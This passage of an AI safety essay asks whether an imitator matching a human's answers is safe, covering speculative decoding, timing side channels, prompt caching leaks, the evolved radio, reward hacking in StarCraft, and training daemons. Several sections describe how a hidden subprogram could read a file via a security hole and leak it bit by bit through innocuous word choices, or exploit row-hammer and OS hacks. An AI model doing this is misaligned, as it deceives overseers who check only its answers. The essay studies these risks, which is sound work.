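Suppose the next token must be "yes" or "no". The large model's probabilities are p = (0.6, 0.4) and the small model's are q = (0.8, 0.2), so the small model produces "yes" too often. It drafts "yes" with probability 0.8, and the system accepts this with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the probability of an accepted "yes" is 0.6. It drafts "no" with probability 0.2, and the system always accepts this. The system therefore rejects the draft with probability 0.2. Since p − q is −0.2 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", the replacement is always "no". In total, "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has probability 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, as in the large model.

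The replacement in step 3 must supply only what the accepted drafts leave missing, and they have already given "yes" its full share of 0.6. Drawing the replacement from the large model's own distribution may seem more natural, but it would give "yes" an extra 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, for a total of 0.72.

The general proof follows the same lines. The probability that the system drafts x and accepts it is

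q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)).

Let β be the sum of these probabilities over all tokens, so that the system rejects its draft with probability 1 − β. Since max(0, p(x) − q(x)) equals p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), these amounts also add up to 1 − β. The replacement is therefore x with probability [p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))] / (1 − β). Multiplying by the probability of a rejection and adding the accepted drafts gives

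min(p(x), q(x)) + p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)) = p(x).

If β = 1, the two models agree completely and no replacement is needed. Since each token has the right probability given the tokens before it, every complete answer does too.

The proof doesn't assume anything about the quality of the small model. As Leviathan and colleagues point out, it could even choose tokens at random. A bad draft model wastes time, but the large model's check removes its influence on the answer. So one large model gives rise to endless query-equivalent systems that differ in how long they take. These are some of the measured speeds for a translation model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), combined with three different draft models:

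| Draft model | Parameters | Share of drafted tokens accepted | Speed relative to the large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 77 million | 0.75 | 3.4 times |
| T5-base | 250 million | 0.80 | 2.8 times |
| T5-large | 800 million | 0.82 | 1.7 times |

The largest draft model agrees with the target most often but speeds it up least. Each run of this draft model takes about 11% as long as a run of the target, compared with 2% for T5-small, and the system runs it seven times before each check.

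Speed also depends on what the system is writing. Suppose the small model drafts four tokens per pass, and the large model accepts each one with probability α, independently of the others. Every pass yields at least one token, because the large model supplies a replacement if it rejects the first draft. The pass yields a second token if the first draft is accepted, a third if the first two are, and so on, with an extra token from the large model if it accepts all four. The expected number of tokens per pass is

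1 + α + α² + α³ + α⁴ = (1 − α⁵)/(1 − α).

Each pass of the large model yields about 3.36 tokens on average when α = 0.8 and about 1.94 when α = 0.5. If a pass takes 50 milliseconds and drafting takes no time, a 300-token answer takes about 4.5 seconds in the first case and 7.7 seconds in the second, compared with 15 seconds for the large model alone.

A small model can predict the end of a standard warning about alcohol, but it will often be wrong about an unusual dosing schedule. So a model that uses speculative decoding tends to be faster where its text is more predictable. The published measurements show a similar difference between whole tasks. With T5-small as the draft model, the target accepted 75% of the drafted tokens in translation but only 65% in summarising news articles. The formula treats the acceptance rate α as constant, but in real text it changes from one word to the next.

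Time and compute can change in opposite directions. When the system rejects a drafted token, it discards the work of checking the tokens after it. With α = 0.8 and five drafted tokens, Leviathan and colleagues calculate that the method is 3.69 times as fast as the large model alone but performs 1.63 times as many arithmetic operations, not counting the time and operations spent on drafting. A customer gets an answer sooner, but the extra operations might raise the electricity bill.

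### How exact is "identical"?

Google reports using speculative decoding in its search engine's AI Overviews, and several of the main software packages for running language models support it, according to *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Some variants accept more drafted tokens than the exact rule allows. When Zhang and colleagues tested six of these variants, resistance to misuse declined much more than accuracy on ordinary tasks. These variants are not query-equivalent to the large model, so a sufficiently good comparison of answers could distinguish them from it.

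Even the exact version of the method is exact only in theory. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) describes an independent version that made a 70-billion-parameter model 2 to 2.5 times as fast, and reports that it preserves the model's distribution "within hardware numerics". Computers round their numbers, and different chips and programs can round them differently. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is ranked as more probable.

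Users usually can't see these differences, but they can be detected. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a classifier that identifies the hardware and software behind a model using only prompts and responses. The same model can therefore fail a strict test of query equivalence against a copy of itself on another chip. In practice, "identical answers" has to mean answers that are close enough for the purpose, so the problem of accumulating errors from the previous section applies here too. The query boundary also doesn't fully separate the answer from the machine, because the answer contains a little information about the machine.

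### What response times reveal

If speed depends on the text, someone who can measure the speed can learn about the text without reading it. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024), an early study, tested this on encrypted conversations. Encryption hides the words but not when each piece of the reply arrives. Carlini and Nasr simulated users who asked for either medical advice or programming help, and ran the models with five methods of speeding up generation. From the timing of ten messages, a classifier identified the topic 89.5% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 50% for guessing.

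Carlini and Nasr also compared successive releases of GPT-4 on easy requests, such as counting to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program to test for primes. The June 2023 release was equally fast on both. A preview version of its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, was about 10% faster on the easy requests than on the harder ones, and the version released in April 2024 was twice as fast on the easy ones. Carlini and Nasr could not see which techniques OpenAI used, and the releases may have differed in other ways, so this is not a clean comparison of query-equivalent systems. It does show how quickly a system's timing can come to depend on the content of requests.

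Later studies measured more than time. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) counted the tokens a model produced in each pass of speculative decoding, or estimated the count from the size of the encrypted data. They used 50 medical questions, so the setting is close to the hospital example. With little randomness in the model's choice of words, a classifier identified the right question from the pattern of counts between 77.6% and 100% of the time across four speculative decoding methods, compared with 2% for guessing. With more randomness, the range was 24% to 99.6%. One of the four methods doesn't preserve the large model's distribution exactly, but leaving it out doesn't change either range. When the classifier was trained only on similar questions from public sources, it recovered the disease or symptom 20% to 40% of the time.

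McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to pick out conversations about one sensitive topic from a large number of unrelated ones in the encrypted traffic of 28 commercial models. For 17 of the models, the area under the precision-recall curve was above 98%, where 100% means that a classifier finds every target conversation and raises no false alarms. The sizes of the encrypted pieces were usually enough for this, although timing helped with some models, so the result is only partly about time. The sizes depend partly on the words of the answer and partly on how the provider packages them, since a provider can group several tokens together without changing a word.

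Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence on timing in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten fairly small open models and recorded the 60,000 encrypted exchanges. Using only timing, a classifier identified the right model 66.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With all 168 measurements of the traffic, it was right 95.7% of the time. In a separate test with the model held fixed, the classifier used the timing of the replies to identify which of six kinds of task the user had set, and was right 55.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. In both tests, the classifier was given the list of possibilities in advance, which makes the task easier than it would be for someone watching an unknown service.

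These ten models also give different answers to the same prompt. A model that writes longer or more predictable replies will have different timing for that reason alone, so the study doesn't show that timing can distinguish two systems with identical answers. *Prompt caching* is a better example of how timing can differ when answers don't. A provider saves some of the work done on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins the same way. In the usual kind of language model, each token depends only on earlier ones, so the saved work is exactly what the model would have computed again. Caching therefore leaves the answer probabilities unchanged, but the answer starts sooner.

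In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They compared response times for prompts the provider might have saved with those for new random prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in a hundred million tests. They found caching at eight providers. At seven of these, one customer's prompt could speed up the response to another's, so response times could reveal what a stranger had recently asked. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues told them. The timing also gave evidence about the unpublished internal design of one of OpenAI's models.

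When a model uses a cache, it can give the same answer to the same query but take a different amount of time, depending on what is in the cache. Someone who compared only the answers with the cache on and off would find no difference, however long they tested.

An imitator's timing can also reveal less than that of the system it imitates. Carlini and Nasr list distillation among the techniques that don't make a model's speed depend on the data, because a small distilled model still does the same work for every token. The pharmacist probably does slow down for difficult cases, and a colleague at the next desk might learn something from this. If so, a plainly distilled model's timing would reveal less than hers, at least until the hospital's supplier turned on speculative decoding, which makes speed depend on the data. Suppliers can hide differences in timing by forcing every response to follow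 the same schedule. Where the differences are visible, customers can use them to check which model they are getting.

### Why a late answer is a different action

A difference in response time can do harm even if nobody is spying. Suppose a nurse asks whether a patient can have a second dose of a drug, and a laboratory result showing poor kidney function arrives two minutes later. A model that imitates the pharmacist has already answered yes. The pharmacist is still thinking when the result arrives, so she reads it and answers no. The two are query-equivalent, because both would answer yes to the question alone and no to the question with the result. Their answers differ here because the pharmacist took long enough to see the result.

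*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines an *agent function* as a rule that gives an agent's action at each time step, based on everything it has perceived so far. If the agent is still working out what to do, its action at that step is a null action, meaning that it does nothing. An *agent program* is the code that produces these actions when it runs on a particular machine. The same program can implement a different agent function on a slower machine, because it takes longer to choose an action and does nothing in the meantime.

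This still describes only behaviour. Russell and Subramanian say that what an agent does matters in the first instance, not whether it thinks. They count doing nothing as something an agent does, because the world changes in the meantime. By this standard, the pharmacist and the model have different agent functions, even though M(x) = T(x) for every query x.

They use the distinction to criticise a common standard in AI, which they call *calculative rationality*. A calculatively rational system eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started thinking. Their example is a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. The program is a perfect player if we compare only moves, but in a real game it runs out of time before making its first move.

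We can also use the definition to repair the previous section's result that equal answers lead to equal effects if four premises hold. One premise was that the system influences later messages only through its answers, but its delays can influence them too. Suppose we divide the conversation into one-second steps and count "nothing" as both a possible message and a possible answer. The proof then works as before, but the two systems must now match after every history of these steps, including the silent ones. The pharmacist is silent for about 240 steps, whereas the model answers at the first. The hospital could make them match by holding back each of the model's answers until the pharmacist would have given hers. It would lose the model's speed, but the answers would still be cheap.

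Exact imitation may not be desirable when there is a deadline. Russell and Subramanian propose that designers seek the best program that a given machine can run, a standard they call *bounded optimality*. By this standard, a program that gives a decent answer within a minute may be better than one that reproduces the expert's answer after an hour. Hubinger's definition, by contrast, also includes functions that no machine could compute in time to be useful.

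Alan Turing's imitation game seems to have taken response time into account. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he gives a sample dialogue in which an interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply comes after a pause of about 30 seconds and is 105,621, which is wrong by 100. An instant reply would have suggested a machine, and a correct one might have too. A comparison that records only the text would include the mistake but not the pause.

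### What a limit on resources rules out

In the examples so far, comparing answers looks like a weak test because it ignores time and compute. We can learn more from the same matching answers if we also know how much of each a system has. Philosophers noticed this when they discussed a machine that can answer without thinking.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. Their machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and types the next line. It could converse as well as an intelligent person, but all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how behaviour is produced as well as on the behaviour itself.

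The table grows very quickly with the length of the input. If a judge types 100 words and has ten sensible choices for each, the table needs 10¹⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Finding an entry could still take few steps, because each word the judge types narrows the search. A limit on the number of steps therefore wouldn't exclude the table, but a limit on memory would. Gurevich and Huggins mention that their definitions of equivalence could compare space instead of time, which would distinguish the table from a program that needs far less memory.

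Stuart Shieber builds on this in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He accepts that a good conversation doesn't logically prove that a machine is more than a lookup table. But any table that fits in the universe covers such a small fraction of long conversations that a judge who chooses her words freely will almost certainly say something it doesn't cover. If the machine still replies sensibly, she has overwhelming statistical evidence that it produces its replies in some more compact way than a table. The same reasoning applies to ordinary computers. With ten choices per word, a model that stores a trillion numbers has room for one entry for each possible twelve-word input. If it responds sensibly to new hundred-word inputs, it isn't looking them up.

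Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that, for conversations of any fixed length, a lookup table that passes the test exists mathematically, so the claim that no program could pass is wrong unless it is about efficiency. Aaronson thinks the interesting question is how a program's demands grow as the conversations get longer. With ten choices per word, a table for n words needs 10ⁿ entries, which is 10¹⁰⁰ when n is 100. A program whose demands grow like n² needs only about 10,000 units of the resource being measured at that length, and this difference might be a good reason to treat the two differently.

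Block had already considered the objection that his machine is too big to build. He replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. He added that anyone who requires the answers to come from a process of manageable size has accepted his conclusion, because that requirement concerns how the system works, not its behaviour. This seems correct about the meaning of "intelligence", but it matters much less to the hospital, which wants to know about machines that someone could install. The director can accept Block's conclusion and still measure a machine's memory to check its size.

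Measuring resources won't be enough for her, however. A memory limit excludes the lookup table because the table is enormous, but M′, the program that hacks its computer and then gives the right answer, fits on an ordinary server. A tight time limit would help only if she knew that a program without the hack needs nearly all the time allowed, and people rarely know the fastest way to compute anything complicated. Even if she knows that M needs 0.9 seconds and sets the limit at one second, M′ has a tenth of a second left for the hack. An ordinary processor can carry out hundreds of millions of instructions in that time, and the hack in the earlier example took only 10,000.

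## What else can running a system do to the world?

Every program does things besides answering. It warms the processor, draws current and changes the contents of memory, and some of this has effects outside the machine. Most of these effects are harmless, and the hospital's director could not record them all, so she needs a way to decide which count as the machine's output.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, has proposed one. He starts with a short program in the Python language:

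```
x = 12
print(5*x + 3)
```

Suppose someone runs a program on a laptop and the number 63 appears on the screen. The laptop's transistors go through a huge number of voltages to produce it, but the user sees none of them. Noise in everything between the circuits and the user wipes out nearly all of this detail, and the 63 survives. On Wentworth's account, a program's output is the summary of the machine that is relevant to things far away from it. A simpler case is a star, whose plasma is very complicated but whose effect on a distant star depends almost entirely on its total mass, its momentum and the position of its centre.

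Write S for the complete physical state of the laptop, s for a summary of that state, and F for the state of something far away. The summary is adequate if

P(F | S) = P(F | s).

Someone who already knows s then learns nothing more about F from the voltages. Designers of chips, compilers and operating systems try to make s match what the source code specifies. If something else about the running program is visible from outside, the abstraction *leaks*, and the leak is a side channel.

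Wentworth adjusts what counts as "far away" to suit the available sensors, so it doesn't have to mean physically distant. Suppose two programs both print 63, but one makes the laptop draw 20 watts and the other 40. Someone watching the screen gets the same output from both, but someone reading a meter at the wall socket doesn't. The director therefore can't get a fixed list of outputs from Wentworth's account. She can use it to state precisely what she assumes when she compares only answers, which is that the answers are an adequate summary of the machine for everything she cares about.

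Noise often makes this assumption nearly true, but it hides a single effect better than a repeated one. Suppose a pattern of memory use shifts the reading on a nearby radio receiver by 1 unit, while random noise typically shifts it by 10. One reading reveals almost nothing. If the program repeats the pattern 10,000 times, a listener can average the readings, which divides the noise by √10,000 = 100 and reduces it to 0.1 units. The signal is then ten times as large as the noise. So the laptop's abstraction might hold for ordinary programs but fail for one that happened to repeat such a pattern many times.

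### X and only X

Yudkowsky's critique of Christiano's programme describes a similar signal. Suppose we ask an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. We can run the program on many scrambled cubes, check that it solves them, count its moves, and train the AI on the results. But the program might also change the contents of memory in a pattern that sends mobile phone signals. We want the AI to optimise the program only for solving the cube, but the tests measure only how well it does that, so they would miss the signals. Yudkowsky thinks a careful team could overcome this and similar difficulties, but that doing so could easily add two years to its work.

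He believes that exact imitation would avoid the problem, because "the outputs have only and exactly whatever properties the human already has". Christiano agrees with him on this point.

Whether they are right depends on which program sends the signals. Suppose the target is a trustworthy programmer, and the hospital asks her imitator for a program that calculates doses. If she would almost never write one that secretly sends phone signals, neither would an exact imitator, because the program is part of its answer. This protection is valuable because it covers even tricks that no human inspector could find.

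The imitator itself could also send phone signals while it works out what to write, and still return the same harmless program as the programmer with the same probability. Exact imitation therefore solves the X-and-only-X problem for the programs the imitator writes, but not for the imitator, which is also a program and of which people have tested only the answers.

### The evolved radio

A training process might find such a trick without anyone intending it. An experiment with evolving circuits shows that an automatic search can at least exploit physics that its designers left out. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Conventional oscillators use a capacitor to control the timing, but Layzell wanted to do without one because large capacitors are hard to build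 into a chip. He connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. An evolutionary algorithm proposed switch settings, tested each on the real board, and bred new settings from those that scored best.

The score depended on the strength of the output, a, and on its frequency. Equipment took 20 readings over two milliseconds. If f is their average frequency in cycles per second, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest readings, then for frequencies above 60 the score was

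a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (25,000 − |25,000 − f|),

where k is a constant. A perfectly steady signal at the target frequency of 25,000 earns 25,000k for its frequency. One that averages 24,000 but varies between 23,000 and 25,000 earns 0.92 × 24,000k = 22,080k. Layzell rewarded strength even if the signal was only noise, because transistor circuits hardly ever oscillate by chance and the search needed something to start from.

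Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. They seem to have amplified radio waves from nearby PCs, and these waves were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. When someone held a hand near one of these non-oscillating circuits, its output voltage often rose.

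The algorithm selected for a strong, steady reading near 25,000 cycles per second, and it produced a radio receiver. Other circuits depended on the laboratory in different ways. Some worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because current flowed through it. Some stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was unplugged. They worked again when the researchers reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but not if the switches were set in a different order. Bird and Layzell conclude that this kind of search can exploit any physical characteristic that affects a circuit's behaviour.

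*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the radio in a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising results from learning and search. It points out that this cheating was possible only because the search ran on physical hardware and not in a simplified simulation. Another case in the collection involves only software. Researchers were training agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II, and the rewards were rising as they had hoped. But the agents had learned to run outside the area in which they controlled their units. The game then handed the units to its built-in AI, which was good enough to win.

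These cases are weaker evidence about imitators than they first appear. In both, the exploit raised the score, but phone signals wouldn't reduce an imitation loss, so training wouldn't select for them. Layzell's algorithm also tried each circuit on the board and kept whatever worked, whereas neural network training usually calculates from the network's equations how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, and radio waves don't appear in those equations.

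A side channel is more worrying when it helps an imitator match its target. If the pharmacist's recorded answers are stored in a file on the training server, a program that found a way to read that file would have a nearly perfect loss. Like the radio, it would take in information by a route nobody meant to provide. Ordinary training might never find such a program, but a search that tried many programs on the real server could.

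### Two kinds of daemon

A trained system might also contain a part that looks for side channels on purpose. Researchers sometimes call such a part a *daemon*, meaning a subprogram that arises during training and pursues a goal nobody gave it. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Demski reports that the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy distinguishes *Cartesian daemons*, which obey the system's intended input/output protocol and do their damage through its answers, from *non-Cartesian daemons*, which violate the protocol. Demski's examples of the second kind include using security holes to manipulate the outside world, and *row-hammer attacks*, in which a program accesses one row of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* gives the example of an AI that hacks the operating system it runs on, as M′ does in Ofer's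 counterexample.

Query equivalence protects against Cartesian daemons as far as imitation can. If the imitator gives the target's answer to every query, a daemon inside it can't give a false answer that the target wouldn't have given. But this doesn't protect against non-Cartesian daemons, which can do damage without changing any answers.

Some daemons could do damage through answers that look perfect. Suppose the pharmacist writes "twice a day" half the time and "every twelve hours" the other half, at random. A daemon that has found an encrypted file elsewhere on the server could use the first wording for each 0 in the file and the second for each 1. Well-encrypted data looks random, so nobody without the key could distinguish these answers from the pharmacist's. Someone who knew the code could copy the file from the hospital's correspondence, one bit per answer. The daemon had to violate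 the protocol to read the file, even though its answers follow it.

Demski describes another way that running a system could affect the world, using the type of learner that Cohen and colleagues use, which asks the demonstrator for help when it is unsure. His simplified version consults many hypotheses and answers only if they agree. As long as one of the hypotheses is sound, a bad one can't force a wrong answer, but by disagreeing it can control when the system asks for help. Demski's deliberately silly example is a self-driving car that asks for help just when it needs to swerve. The requests become rarer over time, but he argues that one could still come at any point in the future, and he regards this as probably the most serious problem with the approach. An imitator's requests for help have no counterpart in the target's answers, so comparing answers can't show whether the requests come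 at the right times.

### Would an imitator look for side channels?

Cohen and Hutter argue that a good predictor of human behaviour probably wouldn't try to take control of humanity and its resources. They are responding to Yudkowsky, who argued in 2008 that it would. According to his argument, the predictor must sometimes decide what to think about, and it makes these decisions in order to predict accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve for an agent that first takes control of humanity and its resources, so the part of the predictor that directs its thinking, which Cohen and Hutter call the *subagent*, would notice this and try to take control.

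They reply as follows:

1. A subagent that pursues a goal must have beliefs about the consequences of its actions.
2. If two models of those consequences both fit its past experience and one is much simpler, it is unlikely to take the more complicated one seriously.
3. In the simpler one, Model N, the subagent's actions affect only the computation that produces the prediction. In Model M, they control a computer on Earth and can affect the world around it.
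4. Engineers build computers to follow a specification. The subagent will therefore never have seen its actions affect anything outside the computation before the prediction was complete.
5. Model N therefore fits its experience. It also covers everything that matters to the subagent's goal, because nothing that happens after the prediction can make it more accurate.
6. Model M is much more complicated, because it must also describe how the subagent's actions affect the outside world.
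7. So the subagent will not believe that its actions affect the outside world, and it has no reason to look for side channels.

Cohen and Hutter accept that real hardware may have side channels. But until somebody or something exploits one, the subagent has no experience that would suggest trying.

Step 1 covers only side effects that the subagent intends. The evolved radio had no beliefs, yet it still used the PCs next to it. This doesn't undermine Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about extinction, since nobody expects a computer to take over the world by accident, but it does mean the director can't use their argument to rule out every harmful side effect.

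The claim about hardware in step 4 is too strong as they first state it. They say that if machines were built perfectly, the outside world would be disconnected from the subagent's actions until the computation produced its output. But a chip's specification mainly describes its logical states, and a chip can go through the right states while giving off heat and radio waves. *Lend Me Your Ear*, whose abstract appears in *Side Channels Are Common*, reports that the built-in microphones of ordinary PCs pick up electromagnetic leakage from whatever the PC is computing. The leakage often survives in recordings and internet calls, even after software compresses the sound.

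However, step 4 requires only that the subagent never *sees* such effects, and most leakage doesn't return to the program that caused it. An exception would be an imitator that runs on a laptop and listens to spoken questions through the laptop's own microphone, because its earlier computation could leave a faint trace in the audio it is processing. A text-only imitator on an isolated server gets no such feedback.

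The subagent could also gain experience through accidents. Cohen and Hutter say these are very unlikely, but training involves an enormous number of predictions. If, for illustration, a computation visibly affected something outside it once in 10¹² predictions, a training run of 10¹³ predictions would contain about ten cases. The subagent would still have to recognise what had happened, and ten such events among ten trillion predictions would hardly change what it had learned. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion probably holds unless the accidents are much more frequent or improve the predictions.

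Step 6 faces a more obvious objection. The human writing an imitator learns from will include text about memory chips and row-hammer attacks, and the imitator must model how these work to imitate a security expert. Demski makes a related point about deception. A text predictor already has to model a complicated world, so it may need little extra description to represent the process training it. He also suggests that a little added code might turn any harmless hypothesis into a treacherous one.

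Cohen and Hutter anticipate the first part of this objection and agree that the subagent must understand the outside world under either model. But knowing how computers work is different from knowing that one's own choices control a particular computer. To compare possible actions, the subagent needs a model that predicts the result of each, including those it never takes. A description of Earth contains at most the actions the subagent does take, so connecting the possible actions to that description always adds complexity.

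This reply shows that Model M is more complicated, but not that it is *much* more complicated, as step 2 requires. A common rule for weighing models halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its description. If the connection takes 100 extra bits, Model M has about 10⁻³⁰ of Model N's weight, and the subagent can ignore it. With only ten extra bits, Model M has about a thousandth of Model N's weight. The textbooks that an imitator reads might considerably reduce the number of extra bits needed, since they describe how programs affect the machines that run them.

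Records of earlier runs might reduce it further. Suppose the hospital trains each new imitator on its predecessor's server logs, which show that certain questions made the server overheat and disconnect a neighbouring machine. The new imitator then has evidence that a computation much like its own had an outside effect. Cohen and Hutter could answer that its subagent has no reason to identify with the earlier program. They argue elsewhere in the paper that facts about physics don't determine what an agent should regard as itself, and that it can plan well without a view on the matter. That answer is reasonable, but the logs still make Model M easier to describe, and they don't discuss this kind of training data in the paper.

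Even ten bits may be enough for Cohen and Hutter's argument if the subagent cares only about its current prediction. Suppose it expects to be right with probability 0.9, and using a side channel would raise this to 1. If it gives Model M a weight of one in a thousand, the expected gain from trying is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. Trying wouldn't be worthwhile if it used up thinking time and lowered the probability of being right by more than that. A subagent that wanted something large and lasting could gain far more, so a weight of one in a thousand might be enough for it to act on. The argument therefore depends heavily on step 5, which assumes that the subagent's goal ends with the prediction.

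The argument for step 5 is that training favours a subagent only for predicting accurately, so the subagent has no need to think about what happens after the network's parameters are next adjusted. But it might do so anyway, because a subagent with long-term goals could predict just as well while it waited for an opportunity. Demski says that researchers know of no general way to rule such subagents out.

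Cohen and Hutter doubt that one would survive training. While it waited, its only job would be to approve the predictions of another part of the network, which requires no ability. They compare it to a network that learns to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists of recordings, and then receives only pictures. The network gradually loses its skill with recordings as training reuses those parameters for pictures. They say that this argument is not conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's design.

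An imitator might also do harm just by planning, which it may have to do to imitate a person who plans. Cohen and Hutter point out that working out which emails to send doesn't send them. The exception is a planner whose available actions are changes to the memory of the computer it runs on, because writing the plan into memory would carry it out. They argue that imitating a human doesn't require such a planner, since the actions in a human's plan are things like keystrokes. Their argument seems right, even for an imitator that works out how a security expert would attack someone else's computer.

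*AI Magazine* published Cohen and Hutter's paper in November 2025. One reader objected online that nobody knows what a human would do after suddenly gaining power over everyone else. This is a fair criticism of the paper's opening argument, but it doesn't affect the argument about side channels. A more important limit is that the side-channel argument concerns pure imitators. The leading language models that Cohen and colleagues describe aren't pure imitators, because their developers also train them to earn rewards. During training, a model rewarded for finishing long tasks on a computer often changes things outside its own calculations, so steps 4 and 5 no longer describe it.

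### Minds inside the computation

Some side effects might matter even if they never leave the machine, like the mind crimes in Ofer's counterexample. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses mind crime in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI trying to understand human psychology might simulate a vast number of people in enough detail to make them conscious, expose them to all sorts of experiences to see how they react, and delete them once it has learned enough.

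Modeling people can help an imitator too. Representing a patient's fear, for example, may help it predict what the pharmacist would say to that patient. A rough representation is probably enough, since novelists write convincing frightened characters without anyone being frightened. But an imitation loss rewards any detail that improves the predictions, regardless of what that detail might feel like from the inside.

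Matching answers don't show whether such a patient exists. A behaviourist might say that anything that acts like a conscious being in every situation is conscious. Even on this view, the answers are evidence only about the imitator as a whole, because they are the pharmacist's answers and the simulated patient never speaks to anyone outside.

*Functionalism* is the view that a mental state depends on its causes and effects, not on what it is made of. David Chalmers defends a similar view about consciousness with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with chips that do the same job. The person's behaviour never changes. It would be strange if her experiences gradually faded while she went on sincerely reporting that they were as vivid as ever. If Chalmers is right, a detailed enough simulation of a frightened patient is itself frightened.

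So a functionalist can say that function settles whether the patient is conscious, but "function" here means how the parts of a system affect one another. M: X → A is a function only in the sense that it maps each query to an answer. A functionalist who wanted to know whether the hospital's server contained a suffering patient would therefore have to examine the computation.

John Searle denies that running the right program is enough for a mind. He compares a simulated mind to a simulated storm, which doesn't make anyone wet. On his view, consciousness depends on the causal powers of brains, which a computer doesn't acquire by running a program. If he is right, the hospital's server contains no suffering patient, however detailed the simulation. But this conclusion comes from facts about the hardware, and the server's answers would be the same if he were wrong.

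The imitator may also be the better of the two systems in this respect. If someone ran the earlier HCH tree with simulated people, each answer could create and then delete more than 100,000 of them. A distilled model that gave the same answer might contain no one. The small amount of computation it uses is some evidence for this, since it limits how much detail the model can simulate. But nobody knows how much computation a conscious mind needs, so the director can't say whether her server uses less than that.

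## What changes when the answers act on the world that contains the system?

Staff act on the hospital model's advice, and what they do changes what they ask it next. The earlier induction result shows that this feedback can never make the model behave differently from the pharmacist if the two systems match after every history and the world responds only to their answers. An answer that might cause a panic when the pharmacist gives it is just as likely to cause the same panic when an exact imitator gives it.

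Feedback therefore matters only when one of these conditions fails. The target may come from a setting in which nobody acted on its answers. The world may respond to what the system is as well as to its answers. Or the match may be only approximate, and then feedback can enlarge small errors.

### A forecast that changes its own outcome

Suppose the pharmacist keeps a private notebook in which she estimates, each month, the probability that the hospital will run out of a certain antibiotic. She writes 0.2, and she is right as long as nobody publishes a forecast. The hospital trains a model on her notebook and posts the model's forecasts on every ward. Wards that expect a shortage order extra, which makes a shortage more likely. Say that publishing a forecast of p makes the probability of a shortage

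f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

The model repeats the pharmacist's private answer, 0.2, and the probability rises to 0.32. The copy is perfect, but the forecast is wrong. A published forecast is right only if p = 0.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5. (The hospital may not want that forecast either, since publishing it makes a shortage two and a half times as likely as saying nothing.)

If the pharmacist had posted 0.2 on the wards herself, the probability would also have been 0.32. But if the query had included the fact that the wards would see her answer, she might have said 0.5 or refused to give a number. A query-equivalent imitator would have to do the same, but it can't learn this from a private notebook. HCH is a purer case of this problem, because nobody can run the tree and so nobody has ever acted on its answers. Whoever defines HCH has to decide whether the humans in it should assume that people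 will act on its answers.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In their main example, a bank decides that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ for the loss. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

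PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], where Z is drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data this one brings about. In the antibiotic example, θ is the published number, and the stable forecast is 0.5.

If the hospital updates its forecast each month to match the latest probability, it will publish 0.2, then 0.32, then 0.392, and approach 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this kind of retraining converges if the loss is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if the data don't respond too sharply to the model. Otherwise it can fail to converge. If the wards always did the opposite of what the forecast suggested, so that f(p) = 1 − p, the forecast would alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever.

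A stable forecast can still score badly. If we score forecasts by their squared error, the expected error of a published forecast p is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p).

| Published forecast | Resulting probability of a shortage | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.200 |

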